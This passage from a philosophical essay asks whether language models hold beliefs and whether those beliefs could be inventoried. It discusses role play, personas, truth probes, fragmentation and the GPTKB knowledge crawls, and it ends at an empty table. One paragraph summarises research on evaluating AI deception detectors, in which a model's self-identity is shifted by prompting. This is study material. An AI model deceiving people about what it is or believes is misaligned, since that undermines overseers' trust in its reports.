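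The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reached a similar view from interpretationism in 2025. They argued that no set of beliefs and desires predicts what the weights will produce in every context, but that we can often predict what an instance will do by expecting it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals in its prompt. The playwright's instance has the goal of sounding like a physicist of 1890.

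Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that only the transcript persists through a conversation, and that users merely imagine a lasting partner. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also reuses what it computed at earlier tokens. When Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active before it began the line, and stored vectors carried the plan forward. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model recomputes nearly identical vectors from the transcript. A different model would compute different vectors and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models brings in a new mind, while Chalmers thinks the conversation remains a single thread.

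Shanahan describes all this as role play. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), he treats chatbots as simulacra of people who use language. A 2023 paper he wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gives the example of a model that says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. Rerunning that step may produce a different object that fits equally well, so the model had never settled on one. On this view, both the physicist's denial of relativity and the assistant's correct answer to the student are role play. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that role play usually requires someone to play the role.

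In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a chatbot's character can have a mind of its own. They imagine Roberta playing the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. We can predict what the Queen does by attributing beliefs to her, but attributing them to Roberta works better because it also lets us predict what Roberta does when she is out of character. Keeling and Street think that no unified mind plays a chatbot's character the way Roberta plays the Queen, so the simplest explanation attributes beliefs to the character itself.

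This works best for the assistant that people normally talk to. The physicist of 1890, by contrast, has something like a player: the assistant, which drops the part when the playwright ends the scene. By Keeling and Street's test, we should credit the beliefs to the assistant and not the physicist.

Beckmann and Butlin also separate the two by distinguishing personas from roles. A persona is a stable set of dispositions that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving. Their examples are the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona that can appear after training on something as narrow as insecure code, and perhaps "Aura", which claims to be conscious. They count Charles Darwin as only a role. They think a persona might be a believer, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which it appears.

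In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted a persona called Aura, and edited the vectors stored from earlier turns to move them towards the assistant. They asked the model who it was ten times before the edit and ten times after. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time before and a "language model" every time after. The persona therefore depends partly on stored activations as well as the words of the transcript. But Aura can still draw on what the assistant computed earlier in the conversation, which makes it odd to call Aura a new individual. Beckmann and Butlin consider both the persona and the virtual instance serious candidates for the believer.

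### What each candidate believes about the clock

The answer to "Does it believe that moving clocks run slow?" depends on which candidate "it" refers to and on the account of belief. The table adds a fourth candidate, the deployed system, which is the model together with its search engine, memory files and other tools.

| Candidate, during the playwright's scene | Dispositional | Interpretationist | Representationalist |
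|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly yes, since they produce that answer in most other contexts | Unclear, because no one set of beliefs and goals fits every context | Yes, if they store it |
| The conversation | Yes, if it would say so once the scene ended | Yes, and it wants to play the part | Yes, if its activations still mark the claim as true |
| The physicist | No | No, if the physicist is a believer at all | No, if something inside represents the physicist's own view and produces his answers |
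| The deployed system | Yes, for the same reason as the conversation | Yes, for the same reason as the conversation | Yes, if it is stored in the weights or in notes that count as part of the system |

A dispositionalist can excuse the conversation's denials as Schwitzgebel excused stingy Joe, who denied having beer. The instruction to play a part explains them, and they are weak evidence of what the model will do after the scene. This excuse doesn't apply to the physicist, because we would expect him to deny relativity. A representationalist has to find out what happens to the model's representation of truth while it plays the part.

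### Does a part change what the model represents as true?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They used truth probes to test how the model represented claims that each character would have accepted or rejected. Some of these claims were modern truths that, like relativity, the character's era would have rejected. The probes' truth scores for these claims did not fall detectably when the researchers prompted the model to play the part, gave it sample facts about the character's life, or trained it on 300 answers in character.

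Training on answers in character raised the scores of old falsehoods, such as the claim that the ether transmits light, by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. These falsehoods still scored higher than similar ones that the character would also have rejected. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the trained models maintained the old falsehoods 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for truths that the character would have accepted. They often retracted a claim while still answering in character.

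A more intensive method, Open Character Training, had larger effects. The model learns first from a written account of the character's outlook, then from descriptions of itself in the character's voice. This raised the old falsehoods by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The training changed the weights, which may now hold some of the character's beliefs. But Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's prompt in place when they tested these models, so the change may not extend to other conversations.

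In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found much bigger shifts in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. Some of the training prompts said it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe wouldn't simply detect which answer the prompt called for. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it praised the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Afterwards the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side.

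Sturgeon and colleagues found little change by comparison, possibly because the pretence was more obvious. Lampinen and colleagues found only small shifts after science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction, and a prompt to be Darwin may be closer to a story than to a conversation that gradually goes astray. The different models and questions could also explain the result. If the obvious pretence explains it, the playwright's scene would probably leave the model representing relativity as true, but a long conversation with someone who sincerely rejects relativity might not.

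Lampinen and colleagues describe the shifts as role play, not as a change in the model's beliefs. This is harder for a representationalist who identifies belief with a truth tag to say, because the tag seems to have flipped. But Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't show that the flipped representation caused the answer. The tag may also mark what the model accepts for the purposes of the conversation, a possibility Friedman and Duede raised about probes in general.

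### Information or a part to play?

"You are a physicist in 1890" and "You are answering visitors' questions at Koraku-en, which is closed today because of a storm" both have the form of statements of fact. We want a model to believe the statement about the storm and only play along with the one about 1890, but it can't tell from the grammar which to do.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about what it was. By contrast, when other prompts cast Gemini in dramatic parts, such as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always got it to call itself Gemini again. Telling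 it to "pretend" to be Qwen also didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. A model has little evidence about its own name apart from its training and its prompt, so it is not unreasonable for it to believe the prompt.

Asking a model to stop role-playing is a natural way to tell whether it believes what it says or is only playing a role, but the request is also new context. If the model then affirms relativity, it may have believed in it all along, or the request may have changed what it believes. In their branching test, Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degree of belief depends partly on the reasoning it has just written, which is some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

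### Otto's notebook and the search tool

Does the assistant know when Koraku-en opens if it has no stored information about the opening time but can search the web? In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked a similar question about Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

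Clark and Chalmers pointed to four features of Otto's case. He uses the notebook constantly, he can consult it easily, he trusts what it says automatically, and he put the entries there because he had once accepted them, though they were unsure whether this last feature was necessary. A search tool is easy to consult but fits the other three poorly. An assistant answers many questions without searching, it should not trust every page it finds, and it never previously accepted what those pages say. Clark later wrote that access to Google from a phone wouldn't count either.

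A memory file is more like the notebook. If a user mentions in March that her mother lives near Koraku-en, an assistant may save a note and load it into every later conversation. In June, the note serves much the same purpose as Otto's entry. But the assistant saved it during an earlier conversation, so if the note is a stored belief, the believer must be the deployed system or a character that persists across conversations.

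Critics of the argument, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, answer that being connected to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinker's mind. They add that thoughts, unlike marks in a notebook, don't depend on convention for their meaning. This second point is hard to apply to models, because people who see them as libraries would say that the weights also have meaning only by convention. Others say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this needlessly complicates the explanation, because Otto relies on the notebook as unthinkingly as Inga does on her memory.

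That reply doesn't help with web search. An assistant that chooses search terms, compares pages and rejects some of them isn't relying on the web unthinkingly, and the most natural explanation for its search is that it didn't yet know the answer. In Audi's terms, it had a disposition to form a belief about the opening time, not a stored belief. The difference may not matter to someone worried about dangerous information, since the user gets the answer either way.

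### Whose beliefs would go on the list?

An inventory of the weights would be the most useful, because they stay the same after release and one list would serve every user. But the weights produce no output without a context. Even an empty prompt is a context, and a model trained as an assistant will normally respond to it as the assistant. Whoever compiles the list has to decide which contexts reveal what the weights hold and which, like the playwright's scene, only prompt the model to play a part.

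A conversation is easier to question, but a list of its beliefs would soon be out of date. When a user mentions that her train leaves at nine, her conversation gains a belief that no other conversation has. A popular assistant takes part in millions of conversations a day, and most end before anyone could list their beliefs.

Characters are unlimited too, since anyone can invent another. If only personas count as believers, there may be few enough believers to list. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study of 275 roles in which four dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation between the roles' average activations in one Gemma model, though it took 19 in a Llama model. But a few dimensions may describe a character's manner without determining its opinions. A physicist of 1890 and one of 1910 could be close together on every dimension and still disagree about whether a moving clock runs slow.

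For the deployed system, the list depends on how we interpret the Otto case. If everything the system can look up counts as belief, the list includes much of the web, even pages that contradict each other, and changes whenever someone edits a page. If only the memory files count, they add little to the list, and an auditor can read them.

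## How many things does a model believe?

A model that believes Koraku-en is in Okayama arguably also believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama or on the Moon, and endless other variations. This is why Chalmers thinks a full list of an AI system's beliefs is probably impossible. Yet a model has a fixed number of weights, which can hold only a limited amount of information. The natural explanation is that a model stores a limited number of beliefs and the rest follow from them. We then have to say which beliefs it stores and how easily the others must follow to count as beliefs.

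Chalmers suggests three ways to shorten the list. A thought logger could record only the judgments active at the time, only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or only those that meet a chosen criterion. The first leaves out stored beliefs. The other two require someone to decide beforehand what is significant or what to search for, which an inventory was meant to avoid.

### A small core and what follows from it

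Someone who knows that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but nobody could store a separate representation for each number. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, representationalists including Hartry Field and William Lycan considered dividing beliefs into a core of explicit ones and the implicit ones that follow from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one test in Dennett's work is that a person must be able to derive an implicit belief swiftly from something they explicitly believe. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so the test sets no sharp boundary on what counts as an implicit belief.

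It also seems to count too much. Schwitzgebel, in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), points out that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who has just read this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people wouldn't have believed it until they did the sum. Before then, they had only what Audi calls a disposition to believe it.

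The problem is worse if the core contains a contradiction, because the model would then implicitly believe everything. Suppose it stores both "Koraku-en is in Okayama" and "Koraku-en is not in Okayama". The first implies that Koraku-en is in Okayama or the Moon is made of cheese. Together with the second, this implies that the Moon is made of cheese. The same short derivation works for any conclusion. We could count only the derivations that the model would make, but then its beliefs would depend on its dispositions as well as on what it stores.

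The test can also leave things out. The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" stored no such rule, or anything from which the rule quickly follows. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes two ways this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the next whenever it finds no good move. If it scores moves mainly by how aggressive they are, few opening moves will score well, so it will get to the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents can force the queen out. The habit would then depend partly on how its opponents play, so we couldn't discover it by examining the program alone.

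Cummins adds that even if the program contained an instruction to move the queen early, it wouldn't believe that it should, because it would carry out the instruction without being able to reason from it or weigh evidence for it. A representationalist who calls the habit a belief because the program behaves as if it had one comes close to adopting the dispositional account.

### A thousand cities

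Suppose a model stores the positions of 1,000 cities. The cities form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and the positions determine the distance between the cities in each pair. They also determine which of any two distances is greater, for example whether Okayama is further from Tokyo than Paris is from Berlin. There are 499,500 × 499,499 / 2, or about 125 billion, such comparisons.

Which of these the model believes depends on how long we let it reason about each question. Suppose it writes 100 tokens a second and needs 100 tokens to work out one distance, so it can work out one distance a second. Suppose also that comparing or adding those distances takes no extra time.

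| Time allowed for each question | What the model can work out |
|---|---|
| None | The 1,000 positions it stores |
| One second | Any of the 499,500 distances |
| Two seconds | Any of the 125 billion comparisons |
| One hour | Which of any 80 cities has the smallest total distance to the other 79 |
| Six days | Which of all 1,000 cities has the smallest total distance to the rest |

To find the most central of 80 cities, the model must calculate 3,160 distances, which takes about 53 minutes. There are more ways to choose 80 cities from 1,000 than there are atoms in the observable universe, and each choice gives another question that the model could answer within an hour. If we count everything it could derive from the 1,000 positions within an hour as a belief, it has more beliefs than anyone could write down.

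Nothing about the model determines which row to use. A limit in seconds also makes the model's beliefs depend on the hardware. If a developer moved the model to chips that ran twice as fast, a one-second limit would include all 125 billion comparisons, although the weights were the same. We could set the limit in tokens instead, but we would still have to choose how many.

### Did Claude know the answer before it found the proof?

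In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its internal Claude models that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation has an eigenvector, a vector that the transformation only rescales (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). The transformation maps the line through that vector into itself, so the line is an invariant subspace.

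The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, and can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof, which passed three proof checkers.

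The answer follows from definitions and standard axioms that the model had presumably learned in training. A set of beliefs is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. If beliefs were deductively closed, the model would have believed the answer all along, and so would every mathematician who accepted the axioms but failed to solve the problem. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* calls a thinker "deductively omniscient" if they know everything that follows from their beliefs, and "logically omniscient" if they know every necessary truth. Ordinary thinkers are neither, and language models plainly aren't either.

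A time limit gives a more sensible answer if it is short enough. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude used 31 million tokens over two sessions to find a different result, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. At 100 tokens a second, this would take more than three and a half days. A one-week limit would therefore count the result as something the model already believed, but a one-hour limit would not.

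The some-prompt definition of knowledge implies that Claude knew the answer before it started if a prompt that didn't contain the answer led it to the proof, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a problem. It is more natural to say that Claude was able to find out. Even after finding the proof, Claude had gained the belief only within that conversation. In a new conversation with the same weights, it would have to find the proof again unless someone supplied it.

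Could we require a thinker to believe only the easy consequences of what they believe? Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this is impossible for a thinker with a single set of degrees of belief. Let q(A) be someone's degree of belief in a sentence A. If A obviously entails B, they should be at least as confident of B as of A. For example, nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next:

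q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

The thinker must then be at least as confident of the last line of the proof as of the first, however long and difficult the proof is. So anyone who gets every easy step right must also get the hard theorems right.

This is why Dennett's test has to start from explicit beliefs. If an implicit belief could also follow swiftly from another implicit belief, a chain of short steps would lead from the axioms to the invariant subspace result. So we have to know which beliefs are explicit to apply the test.

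### Belief as a region

We can avoid dividing beliefs into explicit and implicit ones if we stop thinking of them as sentences. Stalnaker defended the view that the content of a belief is a proposition, understood as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and Lewis held a similar view. A possible world is a complete way things could be. On this view, we can describe everything a thinker believes with one set, which contains the worlds they have not ruled out. They believe whatever is true in all of those worlds.

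For a small example, suppose there are only two questions: whether Koraku-en is in Okayama or Tokyo, and whether it is open or closed today. This gives four possible worlds. A model that places the garden in Okayama but has no view about whether it is open has ruled out the two Tokyo worlds. It believes exactly four propositions:

- Koraku-en is in Okayama.
- Koraku-en is in Okayama or it is open.
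- Koraku-en is in Okayama or it is closed.
- Koraku-en is in Okayama or Tokyo, which is true in all four worlds.

We could write endless sentences of the form "p or q", but each would express one of these four propositions. If there are n worlds and the thinker has left k of them open, they believe 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ propositions. This total is finite but grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 worlds, and a model that has settled all ten believes 2¹⁰²³ propositions, a number with 308 digits, even though its ten answers are enough to describe its region completely.

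Different sets of sentences can describe the same region equally well. We could describe the model's region with the first sentence in the list above, or with the second and third together, since they imply that the garden is in Okayama. Neither description is more basic, so we can't tell from the region which beliefs belong in the core.

The view also suits beliefs that form gradually. A small child may say "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what doctors do. On Stalnaker's account, the child has ruled out some of the worlds in which Daddy isn't a doctor, and rules out more as they learn. A sentence in a belief box, by contrast, would be either present or absent.

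Some representationalists get a similar benefit by thinking of beliefs as maps. If Okayama moves 50 kilometres west on the model's map, 999 distances may change, along with the results of about 499 million comparisons. Moving that one point updates them all at once, whereas someone who kept a list of sentences would have to check each one.

But possible worlds work badly for mathematics. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this view "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are the same proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 already believes the answer to the invariant subspace problem. Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. On his view, Claude discovered that a certain sentence expresses a truth. Few philosophers accept this. It is an odd description of the December result, because Claude constructed an operator that a mathematician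 could study without ever having seen Claude's sentence.

### Fragments

A single region can't represent inconsistent beliefs either. No possible world has Koraku-en both in Okayama and outside it, so a model that believed both would have an empty region, and every proposition is trivially true throughout an empty region. Lewis and Stalnaker suggested that a thinker may have several belief states, each consistent, and use different ones for different purposes, which philosophers call fragmentation.

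Elga and Rayo illustrate it with two people trying to think of a six-letter English word that ends in "mt". Both know that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other could have used the same information to write "dreamt" in an essay, or to answer someone who asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo represent a thinker with an access table, in which each row gives a condition and the degrees of belief that the thinker can use in that condition. Here is a simplified table for GPT-4 and the reversal curse:

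| Condition | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| The question names Tom Cruise | His mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| The question names Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Nothing about her son |
| The prompt states that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother | The relation in both directions |

On this account, a competent thinker needs to recognise only the obvious relations between the sentences they are attending to at the time, and doesn't need every obvious consequence available at once. They think something through by attending to one group of sentences after another and keeping what they learn. In Elga and Rayo's example, Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at first. He works through its parts one at a time, discovers that it can't be true and declines the bet.

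Models that write out their reasoning do something similar, because each line they write becomes part of the text that the network uses to produce the next. Claude may have been able to take each step of its proof once the relevant lines were in the text, but unable to go straight from the axioms to the answer.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who doesn't notice that a move allows an easy checkmate. The player has the relevant knowledge but fails to access it. Schwarz finds fragmentation a more promising explanation than supposing that the player believed in an impossible situation where the move was safe. This is convincing for an easy checkmate, but it is harder to say that mathematicians merely lacked access to the answer to the invariant subspace problem for decades. The difference seems to be one of degree.

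Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that in the cases where philosophers usually invoke fragments, the term doesn't refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo leave open whether the rows of an access table match anything in the mind. They want the table's conditions to be specific enough to capture what a thinker is disposed to do, but general enough for the table to be a systematic description. This balance is hard to strike for a language model, because each prompt could have its own row. The table would then be as long as the list of prompts and little more than a record of the model's responses.

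### A billion candidates for one belief

Schwitzgebel's main argument against a core of stored sentences concerns Cynthia, who believes that there is beer in her fridge. She also believes many related things, such as that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door and that there is cheap beer in the kitchen. If nine features of these beliefs, such as the brand, price, number and location of the bottles, can each take ten values, there are a billion closely related beliefs. If she stored even 1 per cent of them explicitly, she would have 10 million representations of the beer in one fridge.

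So nearly all of these beliefs must be implicit, and a representationalist has to say which few are explicit. Cynthia might store "there's beer in the fridge", or "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", or both, or neither. Schwitzgebel doubts that psychologists could find out which. They might measure how quickly she answers questions about each, but her speed also depends on how long she takes to process the words. He concludes that the distinction has no practical importance and no evidence to support it. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he raises the related problem of which representation causes an action, such as going to the fridge.

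Researchers can investigate this more directly in a language model than in Cynthia. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it both derived Austin by way of Texas and used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so this answer doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Their experiment shows that something representing Texas helped to produce "Austin", but not whether the model used "Dallas is in Texas", "Dallas is a city in Texas" or "the state that Dallas belongs to is Texas". A compiler could pick one of these sentences to stand for them all, but the number of entries would then depend on how the compiler chose to group the sentences.

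### How much the weights can hold

A model may have an unlimited number of beliefs, but its storage is limited. Researchers measure storage in bits, and one bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They estimated that the models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter (in practice, per weight) when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

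If these rates hold for a model with 70 billion parameters, it can store between 140 and 252 billion bits, or roughly 18 to 32 gigabytes. This limits the independent information it can store, which isn't the same as how many things it can believe. The positions of 1,000 cities, to within about a kilometre, take up roughly 30,000 bits, or 15,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. If the model stored a separate yes or no for each of the 125 billion comparisons of the distances between those cities, it would need about 62 billion parameters, nearly nine-tenths of its total.

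We can't use the capacity to count explicit beliefs either. If each belief took 30 bits, as the position of a city does, and the weights held nothing else, there would be room for about 4.7 billion. But the weights also have to store grammar and skills, and beliefs with parts in common may take up less room. The total depends on how the model encodes its beliefs, so we would have to discover that before we could count them.

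A developer can copy all 70 billion weights exactly. At 16 bits each, they fill 140 gigabytes. The copy is complete but, unlike an inventory, it has no entries. Anyone who wants to know where the model places Koraku-en still has to think of the question and then run the model or examine its activations.

Some of the information that a model gives people isn't in the weights. Cummins imagines writing directions to his house and to his friend Paul's house that mention only left and right turns and how many intersections and houses to count. Nobody could tell whether he and Paul live in the same place without following both sets of directions or tracing them on a detailed map. Similarly, a model might give a tourist correct directions to a tea house near Koraku-en without storing the tea house's position, and a complete copy of the weights wouldn't show where the tourist would end up.

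Finding an answer can take a great deal of work even when everything needed for it is present. For decades, mathematicians had the definitions and axioms that determine the answer to the invariant subspace problem, but did not know what the answer was.

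## What happened when researchers tried to write the list?

Since 2024, a group around Simon Razniewski at TU Dresden in Germany has had several models write down what they could state about millions of subjects. The resulting lists are the closest thing to an inventory of what a model knows, since nobody can read a model's weights as a list.

### Letting the answers choose the questions

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues proposed treating language models as knowledge bases, which are databases of facts that people can query. They tested the idea with LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web* that LAMA's 50,000 facts came from existing collections such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain.

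A test like this is a large number of audits. It can show that a model completes "Koraku-en is in the city of" correctly, but only if somebody thought to include the garden. It can't find a fact that is missing from Wikidata or a mistake that nobody suspected. Razniewski's group calls this availability bias, a term borrowed from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it for our habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind.

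In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tried to get round the problem by letting the model's answers determine the next questions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024). Their method works like a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links.

1. Start with one name, the seed. They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945, but almost any well-connected name would do.
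2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about that subject, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, place of birth, Everett). The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and 5 or 10 for a less popular one. It also tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
3. Ask the model which of the objects are named entities, such as people, places, organisations and films. Dates and descriptions stay on the list but lead nowhere.
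4. Make each new named entity a subject and return to step 2. The crawl reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
5. Merge duplicates. The model had used 788,000 names for relations, including both "isA" and "instanceOf". Merging names with similar meanings left 567,000.

Koraku-en gets onto the list if the model mentions it in connection with something else, such as Okayama or Japanese gardens, so nobody has to think of it first.

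### A hundred million statements

The first list, GPTKB, came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model. It contained 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, and took 27 hours and $3,500 to make. Hu and colleagues had another model compare 1,000 of the triples with web search results. That model rated 31 per cent true, 61 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 7 per cent false. The list included characters that GPT-4o-mini seemed to have made up by counting upwards, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Hu and colleagues later estimated that more than 60 per cent of the triples were hallucinations, so they seem to have stopped believing most of the ones rated plausible.

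*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, then one of the strongest models available. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. An automatic check of 1,000 triples found 75.5 per cent true, and a manual check of 100 found 75 per cent true. Some of the others were false, and some made too little sense to judge.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects, and concludes that the model's factual accuracy is lower than such tests suggest. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so the right answer is always among the options the model is shown, whereas in the crawl the model has to produce every fact itself.

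Some of the errors probably didn't come from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they couldn't confirm. In 32, the object was wrong, such as the wrong congressional district for William McKinley. Another nine had obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subjects. The remaining nine had odd relations, probably because the merging step had combined relations that only looked alike. In one, a television series "has method" tt0078588, which is the series's number in a film database.

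The list also revealed things that nobody had asked about and that a tester would be unlikely to think of. When Ghosh and colleagues plotted the years mentioned in it, they found sharp peaks at 1753 and 1758, when Carl Linnaeus published the books that founded the modern naming of plants and animals. The model had recorded these years as the dates when thousands of species were first described.

### Husbands, duplicates and 1.2 million people

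A person who knows that Ann is married to Bob also knows that Bob is married to Ann. In version 1.5, only 16 per cent of the statements about spouses appeared in both directions. The crawl might have missed the others, so Ghosh and colleagues took 100 one-way statements and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse of each. It gave the right spouse in 9 cases, no answer in 13, and a wrong answer in the other 78. The gaps therefore mostly reflect what the model fails to recall, as we would expect from the reversal curse.

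Duplicates inflate the list. The first version had separate entries for "Elbe", "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River", and the lengths listed for the river didn't all match. The opposite mistake is to give two things one entry. In version 1.5, the crawl treats the wife of the stage character Alexander Hamilton as the historical Eliza Hamilton. A crawl that identifies things by name alone would also combine the two gardens called Korakuen.

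*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses this by giving each entity a description and an identifying number. Whenever a name comes up, the model is given the triple it came from and the descriptions of similar entities, and determines whether the entity is already listed. The new list is smaller, with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and people who checked 200 of the triples judged 94.5 per cent of them true. An automatic judge rated 92.8 per cent of triples as true when it was given the subject's description, but only 80 per cent without it. So a triple may need a description before anyone can tell what it is about.

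The best-known number from version 1.5 is its count of 1,200,692 people. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual persons it knew, it replied that it didn't "know" any, then mentioned a range from millions to billions. That reply contradicts the count less than it seems to, because knowing facts about people is different from being acquainted with them, and "know" in the reply may have meant only acquaintance. The count is also rough, because some people appear under several names and the automatic check could not verify the existence of 11 per cent of the entities on the list.

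ChatGPT also predicted that it would know more men than women. Ghosh and colleagues mark this as false, because the list has 1.16 women for every man. But the list gives a gender for only about 22 per cent of its people. In the first GPTKB, nearly twice as many entries were marked female as male, yet more of the people had men's first names than women's. Models may mention gender more often when the person is a woman, so a count of what a model states can differ a great deal from a count of what it knows.

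### Does the list ever end?

Hu and colleagues stopped both big crawls after ten layers, so nobody knows whether they would have ended on their own. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran small crawls, each limited to one topic: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of German companies.

Every English run with GPT-4.1-mini ended on its own. A run on Babylon took about three hours and 20 layers, and found about 1,670 entities. The researchers repeated the Babylon crawl in ten languages, and the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours. In Italian, the model kept producing longer versions of names it had already given, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

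The researchers tried six models, and three finished. Llama 4 Scout had listed 440,000 entities for the topic of ancient Babylon when the researchers stopped it. One was Iraq's central bank, which opened about 2,500 years too late to belong there. Teuken got stuck on a royal name and kept adding the syllable "mu" to it.

Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a big crawl can be trusted on a topic if it reached that topic at least 20 layers before stopping. Both big versions of GPTKB stopped after ten layers, so by that rule neither can be assumed to have finished a topic as broad as Babylon.

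Even a crawl that ends doesn't list everything the model believes. It ends because the model stops producing new names on the topic. The crawl never reaches the endless beliefs of the form "p or q", because the prompt doesn't elicit them.

### Does it come out the same twice?

Giordano and Razniewski ran each English crawl ten times with the temperature at 0, which should make the model choose the most probable token every time. The lists were of similar length but had different contents. To compare two lists, A and B, they divided the number of names on both by the number of names on either:

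J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure, called Jaccard similarity (J), is lower than most readers would expect. If two lists have 100 names each and share 50, there are 150 different names, so J is 50/150, or a third. For lists of equal length, the share of each list that also appears on the other is 2J/(1 + J), shown in the fourth column below. The last column counts names that had an exact match or one very close in meaning, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk".

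| Topic | Average number of entities | J | Share of a list with an exact match | Share with an exact or close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
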